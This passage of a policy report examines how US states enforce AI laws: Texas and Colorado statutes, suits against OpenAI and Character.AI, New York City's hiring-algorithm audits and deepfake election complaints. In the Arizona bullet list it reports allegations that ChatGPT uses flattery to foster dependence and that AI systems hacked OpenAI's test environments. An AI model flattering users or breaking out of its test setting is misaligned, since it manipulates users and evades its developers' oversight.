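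These changes do not show which estimate was right. To find that out, someone has to compare an old note with what the state spent after the law took effect. Colorado's analysts did part of this in 2026, when they explained why the 2024 note had included no money for state agencies. They had assumed that the act would not cover the state's existing computer systems, most of which applied rules that people had programmed. Since then, software companies had added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state's technology office had to catalog those systems and assess their risks.

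That mistake concerned the cost of obeying the act, which the state would bear as a user of AI. Nobody can yet check the forecast of minimal enforcement. Legislators delayed SB 24-205 until June 2026. In April 2026, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing it, or any law amending it, until the rules were finished and the court had ruled in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

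## Have attorneys general used the new AI statutes?

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before anyone could enforce it, but other states have had AI-specific statutes in force for a year or more. In the best-known AI cases so far, attorneys general have instead relied on older, general laws, especially those against deceptive business practices. Texas is the clearest example. Its AI act allows penalties of up to $200,000 per violation, but the state sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under two other laws in October 2026.

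### The statutes in force

| Statute | In force since | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot-disclosure law | July 2019 | No one named; the AG can use the Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Not known |
| Illinois AI Video Interview Act | January 2020 | No one named | None set | Not known |
| Utah AI Policy Act | May 2024 | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation | Not known |
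| New York companion chatbot law | November 2025 | AG | $15,000 a day | Not known |
| New York algorithmic pricing law | November 2025 | AG | $1,000 per violation | Possibly one inquiry, in January 2026 |
| California companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Not known |
| Texas AI act | January 2026 | AG | $200,000 per violation | No suits or penalties by June 2026 |

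"Not known" in the last column means that cases may exist. Neither of the two national reviews discussed below sorts cases by statute, and ruling out a case would require searching each enforcer's own records.

The two oldest laws are also among the hardest to use. California's bot law covers people who hide that a bot is a machine in order to sell something or sway a vote, and a clear disclosure is a complete defense. The attorney general would have to sue under the Unfair Competition Law and prove an intent to deceive. If California has brought no case in more than seven years, that would be strong evidence that the underlying rate is no higher than about one case every two and a half years. The New York laws, the Texas act and California's chatbot law have been in force for about a year, which is too short for a similar inference.

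New York's pricing law has a much clearer duty. *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026), by lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke, explains that a business that uses personal data to set individual prices must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Anyone can check whether a website carries the notice, but a shopper cannot easily tell whether the price was personalized, so the attorney general may still need to demand records from the company.

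The evidence of inactivity is strongest for Texas. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported in early June that the state had sued nobody and collected no penalties under its AI act. The act's advisory council had issued no guidance, and the program for testing AI under relaxed rules had announced no participants.

### What the law firms counted

Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 307 state activities nationwide on privacy, cybersecurity and AI from 2020 through April 2026. Of these, 36 concern AI: one before 2024, nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. Troutman calls AI the fastest-growing category and projects about 36 AI actions for all of 2026.

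Much of that growth consists of announcements, because Troutman counts published guidance and statements of priorities as enforcement activity. Of the 12 items from 2026, seven are guidance or something similar, one is a letter to Congress from 42 attorneys general, and only four concern a particular company. At that pace, 2026 would have 12 company matters, a third of the projected total. In the dataset as a whole, announcements and industry-wide sweeps make up only 48 of the 307 entries, about 16 percent.

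Troutman also appears to have one of the four company matters wrong. It describes a coalition of 57 states and territories against an AI company as a "watershed moment," and its appendix dates the matter to January 8, 2026, with Kentucky in the lead. The complaint that Kentucky's attorney general filed in state court against the chatbot company Character.AI has the same date. The number 57 probably comes from something else, such as a coalition letter.

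The appendix lists no payment in any of the four company matters. This is weak evidence that none was made, because the appendix also lists no payment for California's $12.75 million settlement with a car company, which Troutman describes elsewhere in the report. The firm defends companies in these investigations and presents the data as a reason to hire it, so it has a commercial interest in describing enforcement as "a wave."

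Troutman does not list the law behind each action, which is the biggest gap for judging whether states are using their AI statutes. It also gives each action a single category, so an AI matter can be listed under privacy. One example may be a January 2026 action in New York against a grocery delivery platform, two months after the state's pricing law took effect. If the action concerned personalized prices, it would be an early use of a new AI statute.

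In *New Sheriff in Town?*, Darch (2026), a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, reviewed state laws on AI in health care and wrote in June 2026 that the new laws had not yet been enforced. Darch attributes this to the laws being new and does not describe a search of regulators' records. Darch also dates California's companion chatbot law to July 2027, but only the duty to send annual reports to the state starts then. Operators' other duties under the law began in January 2026. The article is therefore decent evidence that there had been no prominent health care case, but weak evidence about the chatbot laws.

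A count of AG cases would miss some enforcement of these health laws, because insurance departments, health departments and professional boards enforce many of them. In Georgia, if an insurer skips the required physician oversight when it reviews a request for treatment, the treatment is automatically approved, so patients could benefit from the rule many times without a prosecution.

### The cases that states brought

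State enforcement has become much more active since Troutman's count ended in April and Darch's article appeared in June. Ten states have sued OpenAI. The table covers the main matters against AI companies.

| Company | State and date | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies | Texas, 2024 | Consumer protection | Five-year agreement, no penalty |
| Character.AI | Kentucky, January 2026 | Claims about deceptive marketing and children's data | Company now in bankruptcy |
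| Character.AI | Pennsylvania, by July 2026 | Medical licensing | Company's answer was due in September |
| xAI | California and a coalition of 35 AGs, January 2026 | Existing civil and criminal laws | Investigation and warning letter |
| OpenAI | Florida, June 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, nuisance | Lawsuit |
| OpenAI | Eight states, October 14, 2026 | Consumer protection, plus other general laws in Arkansas and Montana | Lawsuits |
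| OpenAI | Texas, October 23, 2026 | Consumer protection and children's online safety | Lawsuit |

Pieces Technologies makes AI tools for hospitals and clinicians. The Texas AG alleged that Pieces had advertised very low rates of hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) without evidence. The state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing and admitted no liability. It agreed that for five years it would substantiate its accuracy figures, tell customers about its products' risks, disclose financial ties to anyone who endorsed them, and answer the AG's requests for information within 30 business days. The settlement relied on an older law, but as Driscoll points out, its terms closely match the information that the AG can now demand from any company under the AI act.

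Pennsylvania used its licensing laws against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. According to Troutman, the state alleged that some of the chatbots posed as psychiatrists, claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licenses, and offered assessments and treatment recommendations. The Department of State asked for a court order to stop this. California passed AB 489, a law specifically against this conduct, but Pennsylvania acted without one.

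Kentucky's complaint accuses Character.AI of marketing its service as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), an article on the AI lawsuit news site Bot Mutiny, lists five claims and mentions no AI-specific statute. The state is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation, the usual maximum under its consumer protection law.

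Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy. A state can generally continue a regulatory case against a bankrupt company, but it cannot collect a money penalty outside the bankruptcy process. In October, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to consider children's safety and users' privacy in any sale of the company. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that several states began investigating after a private wrongful death lawsuit in 2024 and had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Investigations can evidently run for a year or two before much becomes public.

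Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. California's attorney general opened an investigation. Separately, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand that it explain how it would permanently stop Grok from making such images, and to warn that the images might already violate state and federal laws.

AI-specific statutes could matter more here than in the other cases, but most deepfake laws do not apply to the company behind the chatbot. Texas's AI act does apply to developers, though it only bars them from creating or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing illegal sexual images. That ban would be hard to apply to a chatbot that also writes emails and answers homework questions.

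### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General (2026) has ten counts, none of them under an AI-specific statute. Four use the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The consumer protection act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

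One of the four consumer protection counts relies on a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida argues that a company that breaks COPPA also commits an unfair practice under Florida law, which covers violations of other laws against unfair or deceptive conduct. The state isn't using its power to enforce COPPA directly. An AG could use the same method with a future chatbot statute, even one that names no enforcer.

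On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes a shared core allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing and letting harm to minors spread. Arizona's version accuses the company of:

- making false statements about safety, human oversight and whether the product was suitable for teenagers
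- hiding design features that make users dependent, such as flattery and humanlike behavior
- releasing an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
- offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice
- failing to secure its test environments, which led to hacking by AI systems that it hid from consumers

Arkansas added common-law claims, such as negligence, and a claim under its online privacy law for children and teenagers. Montana also used its general consumer privacy law, which requires consent for design features that significantly extend a minor's use of a service. Zweifel-Keegan mentions no claim under an AI-specific statute in any of the eight suits, although the summary could omit a minor one.

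Texas followed on October 23. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) lists only two counts, under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety. Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state also wants a court to bar minors from ChatGPT and require OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models.

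The Texas and Florida lawsuits both accuse OpenAI of offering a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability," and the same private lawyer, Ashley Keller, represents both states. Outside lawyers let an attorney general sue a large company without first getting legislators to fund more staff, which may be why the missing appropriation for the Texas AI act did not prevent the Texas suit. These lawyers can also reuse much of a consumer protection complaint in other states, because every state has a similar law, but they could not reuse a complaint under the Texas AI act this way.

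### Why Texas did not use its AI act

Texas says ChatGPT promotes self-harm, an allegation that overlaps with one of the AI act's bans. Under the act, the state could have claimed at least $80,000 for each violation that OpenAI could not fix, eight times the maximum under the older law. Texas has not explained why it used the older law instead, but there are four likely reasons.

The most important difference is probably what the state must prove. Under the AI act, the state must show that OpenAI intended the harm, and it would be very difficult to prove that the company built ChatGPT to encourage suicide. Under the older law, the state can argue that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. Bracewell and Syed (2026) say in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that the AG's office reads that law very broadly. In its view, a company can violate the law with a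 deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it and it harmed nobody.

The AI act is also more restrictive about investigations. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025), the act lets the AG investigate a possible violation only after a consumer complains. The AG can still use evidence from an investigation under another law. So the office may need the older statute to start an investigation, and the evidence it gathers may already make a good case under that statute.

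The act also has a 60-day cure period, which starts on notice. If Attorney General Ken Paxton had sent notice on the day he sued OpenAI, the period would have run until December 22, 2026, so a claim under the AI act could still follow.

Finally, the AI act has applied only since January 2026, and many of the complaints about ChatGPT concern earlier events. In its complaint, for example, Florida criticizes the rushed release of GPT-4o in 2024. States generally can't penalize a company for breaking a law that did not yet exist. This would limit a claim under the AI act to OpenAI's more recent conduct but would not rule one out.

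Texas chose not to use the act in a case about a chatbot and self-harm. That choice is stronger evidence that the act will go unused than eleven months without a case under it, though the cure period and the age of the allegations both weaken that evidence.

Only the AG can enforce the Texas AI act, so nobody else can bring a case under it if the AG decides not to. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had taken no action against Musk, a competitor of OpenAI who was helping to fund Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. This does not prove that politics influenced the office's decisions.

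### Are the new statutes redundant?

*States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026), by the law firm Buchalter, argues that states already had the laws they needed. It cites a February 2026 memorandum from Connecticut's attorney general, which explains how the state's existing laws on civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust apply to AI. If software rejects job applicants because of their race, for example, a state can sue over discrimination without mentioning AI.

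The cases so far mostly support this view. States have used general laws to challenge false accuracy claims, fake doctors and chatbots that allegedly harm children. Some of the orders they seek also go well beyond the new statutes. Texas, for example, has used its consumer protection law to seek mandatory outside approval of every new OpenAI model, which no provision of the Texas AI act would let the state require.

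However, only Pieces, among the matters in the table, has ended in a settlement, and it produced no penalty and no court decision on what the law requires of AI companies. Florida's claims may be hard to win because they depend on broad standards. To show that ChatGPT is unfair, the state expects to prove that it causes substantial injury, that its benefits do not outweigh the injury, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. OpenAI can dispute each point with experts and data about millions of users.

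A specific statute can make the same kind of case much simpler. To show a violation of California's rule on break reminders for minors, a plaintiff needs evidence that the chatbot's operator knew the user was a minor and that the chatbot gave no reminder, without any debate over whether chatbots do more harm than good. New statutes can also help officials find violations. Darch cites Maryland, where insurers must report every quarter on the treatment requests they deny, including denials that involved AI. The insurance commissioner can use the reports as grounds to demand an insurer's AI policies and audit records.

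A specific law can also become important long after it passes. Texas's first case under its biometric data law, against Meta, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement in 2024.

Lawsuits under general laws may lead to more AI statutes. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, argues that Florida's suit is a likely model for other plaintiffs and draws legislators' attention to problems they may want to ban directly. If a court rejects the theory that an addictive chatbot is an unfair product, legislators who disagree could write a specific rule.

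The argument that the new AI laws duplicate older ones is strongest for laws like the Texas AI act, which mostly forbids harm that a company intends. An AG who could prove such intent would usually have a strong case under older laws too, although the AI act could bring larger penalties. The argument is much weaker for the New York pricing law and the chatbot laws, because no general law clearly requires a price notice or a reminder every three hours. If, through 2028, AGs keep leaving these laws out of complaints about conduct from 2026 onward, it will be hard to explain this by the laws being new, because the typical investigation should have had time to finish by then.

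## How did New York City enforce its hiring-algorithm law?

New York City's Local Law 144 is a city law, but this report includes it because its enforcement is the best documented of any early American AI law. University researchers checked hundreds of employers a few months after enforcement began, and state auditors later examined the work of the city agency in charge.

The law makes employers test their hiring software for bias every year and publish the results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it "first-in-the-nation." The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the mayor neither signed nor vetoed it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) published two drafts and a final version of its rules before it began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

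### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgment in screening people for a job or promotion. Under DCWP's rules, an output substantially assists human judgment only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law doesn't cover employers that treat a score as one of several equal factors, or those that use software only to search a résumé database for people who haven't applied.

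An employer that uses such a tool needs an audit from the past year by someone with no job or financial stake at the employer or the software vendor. The auditor works out what share of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two the tool selected. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. DCWP's rules illustrate this with a résumé-screening tool, and three of the groups in that example look like this:

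| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The Black applicants' ratio is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool scores applicants instead of picking them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

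In employment discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign under the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit" produces a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

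The ratios are unreliable for small groups. In the résumé example, only one of the 14 combinations of sex and race falls below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as these women do, but the published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

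Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

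Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify an applicant. Unlike the Texas AI act, the law has no cure period. It gives applicants no new right to sue but does not affect their rights under other laws.

### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and saved anything that might qualify. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices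 sent only to applicants. The researchers then removed false matches and found two more audits by emailing the employers.

In all, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4 percent) had posted a notice.

The researchers refused to call these figures mass disobedience. An employer might have no posted audit because it doesn't use hiring software, believes its software falls outside the definition, has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, chose not to publish its audit, or posted it where the students didn't look. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. Wright and colleagues named this situation "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

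Nobody knows what share of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, so the compliance rate is uncertain. If only 5 percent did, nearly all of those employers complied, but if half did, only about one in ten complied.

Some evidence suggests that employers held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing business thought that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several recalled clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors would gain from stricter enforcement, so they are not neutral witnesses. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

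The researchers suspect that some employers published nothing because of legal advice. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than a city fine.

The law had some effect. One employer reported that it had complied by no longer using hiring algorithms for New York City jobs.

### What the state auditors found

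In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors concluded that the enforcement system was "ineffective."

The auditors first tested the complaint process by phoning 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as members of the public reporting problems with hiring software. Seventy-five percent of their calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

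DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and the way companies posted the results. These potential violations are unproven, and one company could account for several, so they do not show that half the companies broke the law. Still, differences of opinion can't easily explain such a large gap. The auditors found that DCWP had made its decisions without using its enforcement workbook for such reviews or asking the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

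The choice of companies matters even more than the missed problems. DCWP took the 32 names from Cornell's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. It was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and would not have found any that ignored the law completely.

### Where enforcement broke down

Much of the trouble comes from how the law defines the tools it covers. Two companies can buy the same software, and the law may cover only one of them because its recruiters give the score more weight. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and nobody has to approve the decision. To challenge it, the city would need to learn how recruiters use the score, probably by interviewing them or reading internal records. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the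 employer uses it, and requiring employers to file their audits in one public place. States that write rules on automated decisions, as Colorado has, face the same choice about how to define the tools.

Applicants can't fill the gap, because when an employer illegally fails to tell them it uses a tool, they see no sign of the breach. DCWP's guidance asks complainants for the tool's name and type, but even a lawful notice doesn't have to include the name. Of the six questions that help show whether a law is enforceable, Local Law 144 does worst on whether anyone can see a breach.

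*Worker Protection Metrics*, published by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, shows that the department's labor office received 525 complaints about paid time off in 2025 and opened 305 investigations into it. A worker who is refused a paid sick day knows it at once. The tables have no line for Local Law 144, but they cover only the labor office, so they do not rule out enforcement elsewhere in the department. They still show that the department can handle many cases when people know what to report. With 13 investigators, the labor office won $44.4 million for workers that year and $4.1 million in penalties.

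Wright and colleagues wrote that the law doesn't let the department investigate without a complaint, but the state auditors concluded that it can and rarely did. The auditors' reading seems better, because nothing in the law makes a complaint a condition for enforcement, and the department used published lists to review the 32 companies. The department also blamed a lack of resources for its limited enforcement, rather than a lack of legal power.

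### What an employer risks by ignoring the law

The law allows heavy fines. If an employer used an unaudited tool on 250 days in a year and the city fined it for each one, the total would be between about $125,000 and $374,000. If the employer used the tool every day of the year, the maximum would be close to $547,500, the figure in *Null Compliance*.

The employer also has to consider how likely the fine is. Suppose an audit and the related paperwork cost $20,000 a year, an invented figure. Ignoring the law is then cheaper on average if the yearly chance of a $374,000 fine is below about 5.3 percent (20,000 ÷ 374,000). With a fine at the bottom of the range, the threshold rises to 16 percent.

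Fear of a lawsuit gives employers another reason not to comply. If publishing a poor ratio adds two percentage points to the chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case, compliance costs another $20,000 on average. The chance of the maximum fine at which complying breaks even then doubles to about 11 percent.

If 2,000 employers were breaking the law (another invented figure), DCWP would have to fine about 107 of them every year to give each a 5.3 percent chance of being fined. Its labor office reached 105 settlements in 2025 under all the laws it enforces. If the city fined just one of the 2,000 each year, the expected penalty would be $187 per employer.

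Finding more violators would help far more than larger fines, which would have little effect. The law's notice clause seems to let the city count every applicant as a separate violation, although Wright and colleagues consider the wording unclear. An employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants might then owe up to about $1.5 million, but with a one in 2,000 chance of being fined each year, its expected annual fine would be $750.

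The calculation leaves out reputation, lawyers' caution and willingness to obey. It also assumes that employers know how small the risk is. The 18 employers that posted audits did so within months of July 2023, before anyone could tell how rarely the city would act. Company lawyers have been able to read about the city's rare enforcement since December 2025.

### The agency's reply and the new commissioner

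DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defense, because the department had mostly examined employers with published bias audits and could not tell what the others were doing. The auditors couldn't tell either, so the rate of violations is unknown.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, technical advice from the city's technology office, and closer reviews that could include interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might look at some of them. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consulting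 firm that sells help with bias audits, expect enforcement to become more consistent. The promised changes would make complaints more likely to reach the right staff, but they would do little for applicants who never learn that they have something to complain about.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. It also reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that a new research and analytics division will help with complex, data-heavy investigations. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but more money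 and analysts would address the resource problem that DCWP described to the auditors.

Levine's plans for AI also emphasize using existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), which covered a City Council hearing on AI in October. The council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a further study and a public report on how automated employment tools affect employees.

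By late November 2026, no fine under Local Law 144 had been widely reported. Levine was most active on pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. DCWP had refused to look for violations before Levine took over, and a commissioner who reads the law as the auditors do could reverse that decision without asking the council for a new law.

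## Has anyone been punished under the deepfake laws?

Breaches of deepfake laws should be much easier to find than breaches of hiring-software laws, because people make deepfakes to be seen and hiring software works out of sight. In 2026, candidates and others complained to officials or courts in at least seven states about campaign material that they said broke deepfake laws. None of those complaints has led to a publicly known penalty. But police have arrested people over sexual deepfakes in several states, and some cases have ended in punishment, though no state appears to publish a count.

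### What the election laws require

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026. According to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 28 of these states require a label on content that AI made or altered, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some election deepfakes even if they carry a label. Courts had struck down California's and Hawaii's laws on free speech grounds, leaving 29 in effect by August, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. In September a federal judge also barred Montana from using its law against one political committee, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*.

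A label law lets a fabricated ad run as long as it carries a warning. Colorado and Utah require more detail in the warning, such as who made the deepfake and when. The bans in Minnesota and Texas apply only for a set number of days before an election, but Maryland's applies all year.

States also differ over who enforces these laws. In Texas a breach is a crime, so the police and a local prosecutor have to pursue it. Election officials investigate complaints in Colorado and Oregon. Washington leaves enforcement to the candidates, who can sue for damages or for an order to stop the ad.

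### What legislators said they were worried about

In *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, Goldberg (2025) asked whether states needed these laws. Goldberg transcribed legislators' statements in committee hearings on the bills, sorted them by theme, and compared the results with the risks that older election laws address.

Legislators talked about election security, their own reputations and information. On information, some said voters had a right to the truth or to know that someone had altered a video, and others said campaigns had a duty to be honest. The older laws mostly deal with other things, such as intimidating voters, violating their civil rights or raising money under false pretenses. Goldberg concludes that deepfakes pose a different kind of risk and therefore require new laws.

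That conclusion is about what the older laws leave out, not whether anyone would enforce the new ones, and statements at a public hearing show only the motives that legislators were willing to give. Still, the worry about reputation anticipated the complaints of 2026. Most of the publicly named complainants were politicians who objected to a fake picture of themselves.

### The New Hampshire robocall

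Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote (Axios, *How Arizona is trying to fight election deepfakes*, 2024). Steven Kramer, a Democratic political consultant, arranged the calls, which are the best-known American election deepfake.

New Hampshire had no election deepfake law at the time, so prosecutors used older laws. A grand jury indicted Kramer on more than a dozen counts of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. Kramer argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date. He also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since Biden had not entered the primary and the message never gave Biden's name.

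The acquittal supports Goldberg's argument somewhat, but less than one might expect. A call that tells people to stay home is voter suppression, which the older laws were meant to prevent. The defense disputed the status of the primary and of Biden's candidacy, and a deepfake law that protects only "candidates" in an "election" could have faced the same objections.

The Federal Communications Commission did propose a $6 million fine against Kramer, as the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* notes, and it adopted the fine in September 2024. He was fined under a rule against disguising the number a call comes from, and that rule would have applied equally to a human impressionist. So the largest known penalty over an American election deepfake was not imposed under a deepfake law. It may also never be paid in full, because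 the commission depends on the Justice Department to sue for fines it cannot collect.

### The complaints of the 2026 midterms

By 2026 most states had a law written specifically for deepfakes, and campaigns were using AI heavily. The table gives the latest known status of each case.

| State | Complaint | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Police complaint against Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, September | No reported charge by early October |
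| Colorado | State complaint by Senator Cathy Kipp, August | Hearing officer dismissed it as parody |
| Colorado | Two other state complaints | Pending in late November |
| Montana | Three state complaints about one committee's mailers | Regulator announced dismissal as satire, August |
| Maryland | Five state complaints | One violation found, penalty not known |
| Oregon | State complaint about a congressional candidate's ads | Investigation open in August |
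| Michigan | One campaign finance complaint by July | Not known |
| Arizona | Lawsuit by congressional candidate Joseph Chaplik, July | No hearing scheduled in the week before the primary |
| Washington | Lawyers' letter to a Republican committee, October | No reported lawsuit by October 22 |
| Wisconsin | Lawyers' letter to Representative Derrick Van Orden, September | Van Orden replied with another AI video |

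Leaving out the two letters, there were 15 complaints and lawsuits. Four failed because the material was satire or parody, and one led to a finding that someone broke the law. None is publicly known to have led to a fine, conviction or court order, before or after Election Day. A few may have progressed since they were last in the news, especially in Oregon, Michigan and Texas, where coverage stops before November.

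#### Texas

Texas passed its law in 2019, before almost any other state. It bans publishing a deepfake video made to deceive within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Patrick's campaign posted two AI-generated videos of his Democratic opponent, state Representative Vikki Goodwin. They showed Goodwin at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas," according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026).

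Goodwin filed a sworn complaint with the Travis County sheriff on September 19, and the videos were gone from Patrick's account the next day. *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) quotes Goodwin's campaign calling the removal close to an admission of guilt and Patrick's spokesman calling the videos an obvious parody. The spokesman also said the campaign had published none of them within 30 days of the election.

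The outcome may depend on the dates. Thirty days before November 3 is October 4, two weeks after the videos came down. Goodwin instead counts back from the start of early voting on October 19, which gives September 19, the day of her complaint. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court to accept her count in a criminal case, where judges often resolve unclear wording in the defendant's favor, and then prove that a joke about a shirt was meant to deceive. Because the offense is a misdemeanor, a prosecutor may not think the case is worth the risk.

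#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law requires disclosure on deepfake videos of candidates within 90 days of a general election. The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, was campaigning against Proposition NN, a ballot measure that Kipp had sponsored to let the state keep more tax revenue. In its 45-second video, an AI-generated Kipp works as a grocery clerk and refuses to give a customer change because management is keeping it for education. According to Wilson (2026), in *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law*, the only disclosure was a small line that stayed on screen for about three seconds and read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

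The institute had posted the video in June. Kipp complained on August 5, exactly 90 days before the election, and the state's Elections Division took her side in September. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026), an unsigned article on a local site, reports that the hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the disclaimer was inadequate, since the law requires it to be as large as the video's other captions. But he dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire and parody, and he decided that the video qualified. Kipp cannot file the complaint again.

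The law does not define satire or parody, so the case depended on what they mean. The Elections Division argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything Kipp had said or done. The institute answered that no reasonable person would take the scene for a real event. Under the institute's test, an exaggerated ad would need no label, even if the joke had little to do with the politician's record. The division's test would give officials the uncomfortable job of deciding, during a campaign, which jokes are close enough to the facts.

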